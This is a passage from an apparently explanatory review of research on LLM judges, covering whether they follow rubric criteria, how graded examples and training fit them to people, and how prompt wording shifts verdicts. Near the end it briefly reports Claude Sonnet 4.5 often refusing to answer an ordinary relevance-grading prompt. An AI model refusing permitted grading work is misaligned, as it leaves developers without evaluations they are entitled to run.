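| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

Even the best judge missed about 44% of the changes that mattered. The judges detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers, such as a change from "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of removed hedges. Irrelevant edits changed only about 5.5% of verdicts, so the judges did react to removed hedges, but not often. For the health assistant, removing a hedge turns "ibuprofen may be unsafe with your tablets" into "ibuprofen is unsafe with your tablets", which is the kind of change the developer wants the judge to catch.

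An ordinary comparison with human labels could easily miss this failure. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features, such as length and punctuation, to guess which of two replies people preferred in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot conversations. The best predictor was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A judge could therefore agree with people on about two-thirds of those pairs without assessing what the replies said.

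A low R fits the sceptical view, but it has other possible causes. A judge may be grading the stated property but overlook a missing "may", or its scale may be too coarse to show a small difference. Because the criterion stays the same throughout, the test cannot separate these explanations from a preference for general quality. All seven judges were also small or inexpensive models, so a developer can infer little from the figures about how a flagship model would perform.

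### Stable priorities behind overall verdicts

Newer work suggests that judges differ less in what they notice than in how much weight they give it. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to choose between the replies in 50,013 pairs. The judges also compared the replies on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, with the replies shown in both orders.

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias. For one pair of replies about home workouts, 8 judges preferred one reply and 11 preferred the other. But all 19 rated reply B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated reply A more insightful.

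Cao and colleagues then estimated each judge's priorities from its choices:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w · d)

Here d lists the judge's attribute comparisons, w gives each attribute a weight, b accounts for a general lean towards A or B, and σ converts the total into a probability. Each judge's weights stayed much the same when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data, with reliabilities of at least 0.911. The weights varied more between judges, with an average correlation of only 0.609. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma 4 31B gave following instructions more weight than correctness.

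Judges seem to have their own ideas of quality, in that their priorities are stable and differ from model to model. These priorities can affect the verdict most when the prompt asks which reply is better overall. Narrow criteria seem to work better, since different judges usually give the same answer about a single attribute. But judges can make the same mistake, and agreement was weakest on some of the attributes that matter most. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

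Listing several criteria in a prompt does not determine how a judge weights them either. Cao and colleagues gave judges a rubric of six attributes that predicted a set of reference labels well. With this rubric, the small model Qwen3.5-4B matched the labels more often, but its estimated weights for the attributes moved further from the weights that best explained those labels.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a related measure called schematic adherence. The judge scores each rubric criterion and gives an overall verdict, and a regression estimates how much of the variation in the verdict the criterion scores explain. The result ranges from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. At 0.10, the scores that are supposed to justify the verdict explain very little of its variation, although some of the unexplained part may be random.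 HealthBench avoids this problem because a program adds up the points and the judge never gives an overall verdict.

### Changing the criterion and keeping the text

On the sceptical view, general quality drives the judge's verdict. The clearest prediction of this view is that a judge will often give the same answer about the same text even when the criterion is reversed.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this with HealthBench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They first trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to read a rubric item and predict whether a judge had marked it as met, without seeing the conversation or the reply. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the replies, compared with 0.50 for always guessing the more common verdict.

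Even a fair judge's verdicts can be predictable from the rubric item alone, because some items are hard to meet. For example, most replies will fail an item that requires them to name an obscure drug interaction. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this problem, so they then reversed the criteria.

Researchers took 1,000 conversations with replies from two models, Gemma and Llama. They had a third model, Mistral-7B, rewrite the rubric items to ask for the opposite. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of Llama's.

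In nearly all the failures, the judge marked neither the original item nor its opposite as met. This happened for 82.4% of Gemma's replies, while the judge marked both as met for only 0.8%. Perhaps the judge considered these replies poor and failed them regardless of the item, as the sceptical view predicts. But failing both items can also be correct. If the original item is "advises calling an ambulance" and the rewritten one is "advises against calling an ambulance", a reply that never mentions ambulances meets neither. Only a strict negation, such as "does not advise calling an ambulance", guarantees that one of the two is met. The researchers checked whether the rewritten items reversed the original meaning, but an item can pass that check without being a strict negation.

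The choice of judge is an even better reason for caution. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and the model that wrote the reversals was about as small. In a companion experiment, the researchers kept the rubric item fixed and had Mistral-7B write one reply to satisfy it and another to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. Random guessing on each reply would get both right 25% of the time. If the judge was this weak, or the test replies were this unclear, its failure to follow the criterion may just be a failure to understand the task. Bagaria and colleagues tested only one judge, so their experiments cannot establish their claim that "This is not a model capacity limitation".

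Research on political texts partly answers the objection about size. Social scientists sort documents into categories that they define in a codebook. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposed swapping the names of the categories while leaving the definitions unchanged. If the definition of a march appears under the name "rally", a model that follows the codebook should label a march as a rally.

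Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three datasets in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions in 10.75% of cases and kept the original labels in 55.8%. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B, tested on a sample of 200 reports, followed the new definitions in 24.5% of cases and kept the original labels in 57.0%. But on sentences from party manifestos, Llama never followed the new definitions and kept the original labels in 49.5% of cases. The tendency to apply familiar meanings is therefore not confined to very small models.

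However, a human coder who found the definition of a march under "rally" in a swapped codebook might reasonably suspect a printing error. The test also asks the model to accept a new name for a familiar category, which is different from drawing a boundary in a new place. In an ordinary judge prompt, the name and the definition mostly agree. The risk lies where they differ, such as in the health assistant's rule that a general disclaimer does not count as stating uncertainty. *Codebook LLMs* warns of systematic errors when a definition departs too far from the concept a model learned in training.

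Some disagreements with people may instead arise because the judge follows the written criterion more literally than the human graders did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) raises this possibility for essays by people learning English. The graders may have compared each essay with other learners' essays, while the judges had only the rubric's descriptions of each level. The judges' scores were closest to people's where a description referred to something visible in the text. Where its meaning seemed to depend on the graders' habits or on the wider set of essays, all the LLM judges' scores differed from people's in the same direction. The study's data cannot show whether this came from literal reading, preferences shared from training, or a tendency to avoid top marks. Still, a low correlation with human grades is poor evidence that a judge ignored its instructions if the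 people were also following unwritten ones.

### Newer models and the missing test

In the closest test on more recent proprietary models, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, but kept the criterion and the descriptions of each level. They then converted each reversed score s to the usual direction as 6 − s. A judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score on both scales after this conversion.

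Judges also vary between identical runs, so Kim and colleagues repeated the ordinary prompt and calculated

loss from reversal = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary and a reversed run

On SummEval, GPT-5.4 agreed with itself on 86.2% of scores when the prompt stayed the same and 81.9% when the scale was reversed. Gemma 4 31B's agreement fell further, from 97.7% to 80.8%. Reversing the scale reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five datasets. GPT-5.4's agreement fell by about 4 percentage points or less on four of the datasets, but by 15.5 percentage points on the fifth, which used a ten-point scale.

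These results count against the extreme sceptical view that the judge barely uses the rubric, because GPT-5.4 usually adjusted its scores to fit the numbers' new meanings. But reversing the scale doesn't change which text is best, so a judge could follow the new numbering perfectly and still grade general quality instead of the property named in the prompt.

Newer judges can also fail to give the verdict their instructions call for, even after finding the relevant evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges decided what a set of evidence implied about a claim, and their instructions allowed them to answer that the evidence conflicted. In one version of the task, they first listed the evidence for and against the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra then gave a one-sided verdict on 27 claims for which the correct answer was "conflicting", although in 18 of them it had listed evidence for the other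 side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. These are shares of the judges' errors, so they do not measure how often such errors occur.

No published study appears to have tested judges built on current flagship models by reversing the criterion while keeping the texts fixed. The sceptical view has solid support for older and smaller models but remains largely untested for the most capable judges. A convincing experiment would use strict negations of the criteria, have people confirm the correct verdict under both versions, and repeat the original prompt to measure random changes. It would also need texts in which general quality and the criterion conflict. For the health assistant, one reply could be polished and accurate but omit the relevant doubts, while another could be clumsy and badly spelled but state the right doubt next to the right claim. A judge that follows the criterion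 would fail the polished reply and pass the clumsy one, then swap those verdicts when the criterion became "the reply does not say what it is unsure of".

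## The case for fitting the judge to graded examples

Some qualities are easier to recognise than to describe. A clinician may see that a reply hides an important doubt but struggle to write a rule that would catch similar replies. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight practitioners as they tried a tool for building judges. One said that criteria are hard to phrase for the model, and that "it can also just be hard in your own mind" to know what makes a title good.

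Supporters of fitting want the clinician to grade some replies, and they want those grades to shape the judge along with the written criterion. If the judge has its own idea of quality, the grades will at least show where it departs from the clinician's. There are four main ways to use them:

| Method | What the developer supplies | What the grades change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt selection | Candidate prompts and graded replies | The wording of the prompt |
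| Few-shot calibration | One prompt and a few graded replies | The examples in the prompt |
| A fitted map | The judge's scores and people's scores for the same replies | A formula applied to the judge's scores |
| Training | Many criteria, replies and verdicts | The model's weights |

### Choosing a prompt by its score

In prompt selection, the developer runs several prompts on the same graded replies and keeps the one whose verdicts agree best with the clinician's. EvalGen, for example, picks among candidate graders using grades that its user gives during the process.

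A language model can also write the candidate prompts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) instructs a model to work out why the current prompt led to each error, then fix the problem by rewriting existing text instead of piling "additional notes" at the end. *SPEAR* (2026) uses a similar optimiser on judges that check a hiring assistant, for instance whether it extracted the right job location from a recruiter's message. Three annotators label each case, an in-house expert settles the final label, and the optimiser tries to raise the judge's kappa with the expert.

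The method needs enough labels to distinguish a better prompt from one that scored well by chance. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports labelling 540 items to tune the prompt for a faithfulness judge and another 108 to test it. Pan and colleagues say the main limit of AutoCalibrate, an earlier method that builds criteria from expert labels, is that such labels are scarce.

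*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a large gain from learning a bank of rubric items instead of a whole prompt. On RubricBench, where the judge picks the better of two replies, five judges averaged 80.6% accuracy with the learned items, compared with 57.4% with no rubric and 57.3% with rubrics they wrote themselves. The items helped all five judges, including models from different families. But the bank had no item for whether a reply had performed the task, which a person writing a rubric would probably have put first.

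### Graded examples in the prompt

The health assistant's prompt already contains one reply that passes and one that fails. Few-shot calibration takes such examples from people's actual grades and requires far fewer labels than prompt selection.

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), experts graded 30 answers. A program chose examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of them, and the researchers tested the judge on the other 10. Its average agreement with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86 out of 1. The judge had been too strict about completeness, and the examples reduced this bias from 0.12 to 0.08. Ten answers are too few to establish a gain of this size.

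The effect also varies from judge to judge. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) added five graded examples per criterion to the prompts of four small models that check compliance rules. Agreement with the labels rose by 5.1 to 11.8 percentage points for three of them, or roughly two to five of the 44 test cases. The fourth, Qwen3 1.7B, gained nothing overall, but its agreement rose by 43.7 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another.

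Adding examples to the prompt can make even larger models less accurate. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gave judges two to four randomly chosen examples before asking them to compare replies for which human preferences were known. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.7%, while GPT-4's fell from 75.8% to 64.9%. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) used only examples on which the human graders agreed, and still found little improvement in most cases. One exception was Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with people on fluency, which rose from 4.5% to 35.6%.

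### A map from the judge's scores to people's

The third method does not change the judge or its prompt. The developer collects the judge's scores and a clinician's scores for the same replies, then fits a formula that predicts the clinician's scores from the judge's.

Suppose the clinician scores four replies from 1 to 5 for how well they express uncertainty. Judge A applies the criterion correctly but scores each reply one point too high. Judge B scores polish, which in these replies is unrelated to how well they express uncertainty.

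| Reply | Clinician | Judge A | A after fitting | Judge B | B after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

The simplest map is a straight line:

predicted clinician score = a + b × judge's score

The developer picks the a and b that minimize the squared errors. For Judge A, that gives a = −1 and b = 1, and every prediction is right. Judge B's scores have no correlation with the clinician's, so b is 0 and a is 2.5, the clinician's average. A curve would do no better, because the clinician's scores average 2.5 both for the two replies that Judge B scored 4 (a 1 and a 4) and for the two that it scored 2 (a 2 and a 3).

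Judge B's typical error (root mean squared error, or RMSE) still falls from 1.58 to 1.12, although the fitted judge now gives every reply the same score. A developer who looked only at the error would think fitting had helped. Even for Judge A, fitting has limits. If its scale stops at 5, it gives a 5 to replies the clinician scored 4 and to those the clinician scored 5, and no map can separate them again.

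A map can do more if the judge answers several questions. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, wanted to predict how satisfied a person would be with a conversation about IT problems. They asked GPT-3.5 about overall satisfaction and eight narrower matters, including conciseness and the quality of citations, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. A small neural network turns all these probabilities, x, into a prediction for a particular annotator a. Its first layer is

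z = σ((W + Wₐ)x)

where W holds weights common to all annotators, Wₐ holds adjustments for annotator a, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Later layers convert z into a probability for each score, and the prediction is the weighted average, as in G-Eval.

Hashemi and colleagues fitted the network to 741 annotations of synthetic conversations by 24 annotators. They then tested it on 223 real conversations, each scored by the annotator who had taken part in it:

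| Prediction of overall satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | RMSE | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the training data | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's answer about satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same answer after fitting | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers after fitting | 0.42 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5's direct answer was worse than always predicting the average. Fitting that answer alone gave almost the same error as predicting the average, much as it did for Judge B. The other eight answers supplied information that the direct answer lacked.

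The reported fall in error is hard to reconcile with the modest correlation. If predictions have correlation r with a set of scores, their RMSE must be at least √(1 − r²) times the scores' standard deviation. On held-out synthetic conversations r was 0.40, so the RMSE should be at least 92% of the standard deviation, but it was about half. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated the two figures differently, for example by averaging correlations within annotators. The correlation is safer to rely on, and on real conversations it was only 0.35, so the fitted judge still ranks them poorly.

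Much of the gain also came from learning individual annotators' habits. Without the per-annotator adjustments Wₐ, the correlation on real conversations was 0.20, so a developer should expect the judge to predict a new clinician's verdicts less well than those of the annotators it was fitted to.

There is also little evidence that a fitted map still works when the task changes. Hashemi and colleagues moved from synthetic to real conversations but kept the same IT topics. Their map depended heavily on one question about whether citations were present, and removing it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08. A map like this could fail badly on an assistant that never cites anything. Likewise, if the health assistant's franker replies are longer, a map may reward length and then fail when a new version of the assistant writes long, overconfident replies.

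A fitted formula can also combine scores from several judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten judges score 2,000 replies, each for a different quality, and fitted a formula to combine the scores. It explained 57.8% of the variation in the target scores, compared with 49.8% for the judges' plain average. A straight line fitted to the average explained 54.4%, so more than half of the improvement came from the kind of rescaling that fixed Judge A. The target scores came from a language model playing 14 personas, such as a child and a professor, so the result doesn't show closer agreement with people.

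*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* used human labels. It added a fitted map to prompts with graded examples, and agreement with people rose by an average of 112% relative to the unfitted judges. Relative gains like this can look large when agreement starts as low as 4.5%.

### Training the judge

Training goes furthest, because it changes how the model reads both the criterion and the text. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Prometheus*. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000, some as specific as whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss. GPT-4 then wrote 20 tasks for each rubric and five replies to each task, one for every score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. The researchers trained Llama 2 Chat, an open model, on these 100,000 examples to write feedback and then a score when given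 the task, a reply, the rubric and a reference answer.

None of Prometheus's training labels came from people. Even so, the 13-billion-parameter version had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. The test used 45 replies, each with a different rubric, so it does not measure how well Prometheus separates good replies from bad ones on any single criterion.

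More recent trained judges differ in what they learn from and how they give a verdict. *CDRRM* (2026) trains a judge on the justifications a stronger model gives, when shown a rubric, for preferring one reply to another. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on a model with just 1.7 billion parameters. The probe agreed more closely with the labels on individual rubric items than the model's written verdicts or its probabilities for "yes" and "no" did.

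Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, also do without written verdicts. Their judge converts the reply with its criterion into one vector, converts each level description into another, and compares them:

P(level k) = exp(100 × cos(reply, level k)) / Σⱼ exp(100 × cos(reply, level j))

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point the same way. Paramasivam and Rajkumar trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 34,261 graded examples covering 2,284 criteria. Training took 2.8 hours on one graphics processor. On criteria that were absent from training but came from the same sources, the trained judge chose the right level 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Qwen3-8B without this training, given the rubric in a prompt.

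### Criteria that were absent from training

A developer with an unusual criterion needs a trained judge to follow rubrics it has never seen. Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4's scores was almost the same on new rubrics (0.860) as on rubrics from its training set (0.861), but this is limited evidence that it followed the new ones, because GPT-4 had written their replies by the same procedure. A reply written to deserve a 1 was probably poor in ways anyone could see without the rubric. When Kim and colleagues trained a smaller version without any rubrics, its correlation on the new set fell only from 0.847 to 0.745, so the rubrics helped, but most of the agreement did not depend on them.

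On three other benchmarks, the larger Prometheus reached correlations of only about 0.47 with GPT-4's scores. Prometheus's prompt template, reproduced in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), calls for feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric". To test whether Prometheus was following its instructions, Huang and colleagues used the smaller version to detect toxic messages, first with a prompt adapted to toxicity and then with its original general prompt. Accuracy was 77.1% with the adapted prompt and 81.2% with the general one. GPT-4, with no special training, reached 94.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned such judges into classifiers for one kind of task, which no longer responded much to new instructions.

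The judges of 2026 do better on new criteria, but they show the same weakness when the rubrics come from an unfamiliar source. RubriX was less accurate than Jev, a commercial model built for choosing among fixed answers, on six of eight sets of human labels. On BiGGen, whose rubrics are specific to each task, its rankings of replies matched human rankings less closely than the untrained Qwen3-8B's did, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.434 against 0.527. On HealthBench's criteria about hedging, the most relevant test for the health assistant, RubriX's correlation with physicians was 0.154, no better than the untrained model's 0.160, while Jev's was 0.483. RubriX processes the reply and the level descriptions separately, and its makers warn that this limits verdicts that depend on checking a specific fact against the rubric.

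Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Change*, ran a cleaner test with 500 student essays that people had graded on six rubrics, such as the use of counterarguments. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on four rubrics at a time and tested it on new essays under the other two. Training raised macro-F1 from 0.222 to 0.353, but accuracy only from 37.2% to 39.9%. GPT-5 reached a macro-F1 of 0.450 from a prompt alone. The untrained model had given most essays one of a few common scores, so much of the improvement probably came from learning how graders use the scale, which carries over to any rubric.

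Fine-tuned judges also have trouble with new subject matter. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that nearly all the judges it tested were less accurate on new replies to unseen questions than on new replies to questions from their training data. Training therefore suits a developer who will apply a stable set of criteria to similar texts many times.

### Whether fitting removes errors or copies them

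Fitting moves a judge towards its labels, including any errors in them. Sprejer and colleagues tested this by corrupting the scores they used for fitting. Adding random noise to 30% of the scores did limited damage. But when they squeezed half the scores towards the middle of the scale, or shifted half of them consistently, the fitted formula explained less than 40% of the variation in the true scores.

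A judge can also learn the wrong pattern from correct labels. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied judges that read a log of an AI agent's actions and pick out the step where it went wrong. In one dataset, the method used to plant errors also made the agent's written reasoning stop right after the faulty step in 310 of 311 logs. Judges trained on this dataset found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, with only a prompt, found it 58.8% of the time. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step without changing the error, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, and the prompted judges' accuracy fell by at most 9. Finding a faulty step is a different task from grading against a rubric, but a judge trained to grade how replies express uncertainty could learn a similar shortcut if, for example, every passing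 reply in its training data contained the words "I can't tell".

Training can nevertheless correct a mistake that prompted judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares LLM judges with *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It covers 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion. On essays by English learners, human raters put 36.3% of their scores in the top two levels, while Jev and three inexpensive LLM judges each put at most 4.2% there. The Decider, a decision model that Perplexity trained from an open model, gave exactly the human score 51.0% of the time, about as often as one rater matched the others. The LLM judges did so 14.1% to 29.8% of the time. A fitted map might also have closed part of this gap, since the judges' scores were too low on average, but the study did not include one.

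Elsewhere, the two kinds of judge mostly made the same mistakes. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded texts and checked the LLM judges' answers. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Shared training signals may be one reason. The Decider's training code uses a GPT-5.6 model to label synthetic examples, and one of the LLM judges belongs to the same model family. TypeSafe, which makes Jev, does not disclose its training data.

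The overlap matters because LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as decision models, so an obvious plan is to have a decision model grade everything and pass only its doubtful cases to an LLM judge. This plan often cost less than half as much as the best LLM judge. But when the second stage was an inexpensive LLM judge, the plan never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the most favourable cut-off. The decision model does not pass on its confident mistakes, so the LLM judge cannot correct them, and it would usually have repeated them anyway.

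Some of these shared mistakes may not be real mistakes. Among texts that several people had graded, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on texts the graders disagreed about.

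## Whether the effect of a prompt's wording can be predicted

The health assistant's developer could ask the judge "Does the reply say what it is unsure of?" or "Does the reply state its own doubts?" The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but they may produce different verdicts on some replies, and the developer would like to know beforehand which ones. Prompt selection avoids the need to predict this by testing each candidate prompt on graded replies, but many developers write a judge prompt before they have any graded replies.

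### Separating wording from random variation

Judges vary between identical runs because models usually pick their words partly at random and the servers that run them can introduce small numerical differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same two replies 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. Some of this variation may come from the order of the replies, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness) to zero cut the share of differing verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

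A test of wording therefore has to subtract this ordinary variation, as the test with reversed scales did. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did the same with 880 items from datasets that people had already labelled. The items cover four tasks: checking whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence, choosing the more relevant of two passages and choosing the better of two replies. Each task has five short templates, and each item came with two of them. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The researchers ran both wordings twice on each of 25 judges and calculated

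wording effect = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeat runs of one wording

On coherence, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score under both wordings for 79.2% of summaries, and the same score on repeat runs for 99.8%. Its wording effect is 0.792 − 0.998 = −0.206, which means that rewording the prompt changed about 21 more scores per 100 than rerunning it did.

A little algebra shows how to read this number. Suppose the judge gives verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. Runs with different wordings agree with probability Σ pₖqₖ. Repeat runs agree with probability Σ pₖ² under one wording and Σ qₖ² under the other. Subtracting the average of those two gives

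expected wording effect = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

This can never be positive, and it is negative whenever the wordings lead to even slightly different probabilities. A negative effect is therefore unsurprising, and only its size matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat effects smaller than 0.02 in size as unimportant, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results.

The formula also shows that a noisy judge can look more robust than it is. If rewording moves the probability of a pass from 1 to 0, the effect is −1. If it moves the probability from 0.7 to 0.3, the most likely verdict still reverses, but the effect is only −0.16. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a wording effect of −0.054 on coherence, much smaller than Haiku's. The effect looked small because its scores matched for only 67.0% of summaries on repeat runs with the same wording, compared with 61.6% across wordings. The researchers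 therefore set aside every result in which a judge's repeat runs matched less than 90% of the time, which removed 11 of 98 results.

The software around a judge can have the same effect. When Haiku graded the summaries in batches inside an agent harness (software for running a model as an agent), its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of the prompt's wording shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. A developer who tests a judge in one setup and uses it in another could be badly misled.

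### What rewording changed

Averaged over the judges with usable results, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Possible answers | Judges | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | −0.045 |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | −0.034 |

These averages are less certain than they look, because related models tend to behave alike. Seven of the 25 judges, for example, are Qwen models from Alibaba. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by vendor, only the effects on coherence and factuality clearly exceeded the 0.02 threshold. The effect on preference narrowly missed doing so, and the effect on relevance was not close. Wording could still matter on those two tasks, since more than half of the individual results on each were too imprecise to detect an effect of the size they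 reported.

Coherence stands out mainly because it is scored on a five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer than a two-point scale does. When the researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the coherence effect shrank by 59%, from −0.181 to −0.074. It was still the largest of the four, at about 1.3 times the effect on factuality. Splitting the scale at another point would give a somewhat different figure.

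Most of the changes in coherence scores were also only one point. A change that small may not matter to someone who averages the scores of thousands of summaries, but it matters a lot near a pass mark. If the pass mark is 4, a text whose score drops from 4 to 3 fails.

A yes-or-no question reduces the number of visible changes but doesn't necessarily make the judge more stable. For example, if rewording the prompt lowers the probability of a pass from 0.95 to 0.60, a judge at temperature zero still answers "pass", and its answer doesn't show that the verdict is now much closer to a fail.

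Model size did not predict stability in the one model family that allowed a clean comparison. On relevance, the wording effects for Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were −0.032, −0.004 and −0.036. Newer models were not reliably more stable either. Among the 16 judges with usable results on every task, the new Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable, but Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least. The choice of judge does matter, since the effects on coherence ranged from −0.062 to −0.332, but it has to be based on testing.

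JudgeSense includes no OpenAI models and few flagship models from other companies, and all its prompts are in English. None of its templates defines the criterion, so the health assistant's developer can't use it to estimate how much rewording matters in a prompt with a definition and graded examples.

Nobody independently checked that the paired wordings require the same judgment, either. The researchers used a program to confirm that both wordings allow the same answers and that "yes" means the same thing in each, and they published all 20 templates. This check was worth doing because an earlier version of the benchmark included a template that asked whether a response contained errors. A judge that answered both wordings correctly would say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, which the benchmark counted as inconsistent. The researchers have since withdrawn that version's results.

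Yagubyan found an apparently larger effect. A new template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions, each put to two judges). But the new template also told the judge to work step by step, so more than the wording changed. The replies were deliberately close in quality, and each majority came from only 20 runs. On the less stable questions in the main experiment, the majority verdict from 15 runs matched that from all 50 only about 90% of the time, so one or two of the five reversals could easily be chance.

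Older results have a similar problem. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), Badshah and Sajjad found that Mistral 7B changed 18% of its verdicts on 100 answers when they stopped asking it for an explanation. Its verdicts had been stable when they repeated the original prompt, so the new prompt caused the change. But the new prompt changed the task as well as the wording.

### Whether the sensitivity is an artefact of scoring

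Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. Traditional scoring either compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options or looks for an answer in a fixed format. It can therefore mark a right answer wrong because its form is unexpected, so a new template may change the score by changing only the form of the answer.

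The scoring method could make a large difference to how much accuracy varied across prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When an LLM judge compared the same model's answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.005. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where traditional scoring could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

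This is a good reason to distrust older claims about how fragile language models are. But Hua and colleagues varied the prompt of the model that answered the questions and kept the judge's prompt fixed. Their results show that a judge can handle differences in how answers are phrased, but not how rewording the judge's own instructions would affect its judgments.

The objection could still apply to judges when a program can't read some of their verdicts. JudgeSense counts an unreadable verdict as a disagreement, which greatly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on relevance. Sonnet's answers were unreadable 32.7% of the time under one wording and 12.2% under the other, and it often refused to answer. JudgeSense excludes that result because Sonnet's agreement with itself was too low, but smaller numbers of unreadable answers may have inflated the relevance effect for other judges. Unreadable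 answers can't explain the effect on coherence, where no judge gave them more than 0.8% of the time.

Separating averages from single verdicts also makes the two sets of findings easier to reconcile. If one prompt wrongly fails five good replies and another wrongly fails five different ones, the pass rate is the same but ten verdicts differ. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 300 questions, each asked with 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template, although overall accuracy hardly changed. A developer who only wants to know whether this month's assistant is better than last month's may be fairly safe with either prompt, but one who uses the judge to block individual replies is not.

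### Looking for warning signs in the prompt

If rewording a prompt changes some verdicts, developers may be able to learn which rewordings are risky. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a rewording is risky, using five models and 12 datasets. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each judge prompt, then asked people to rate whether the versions set the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

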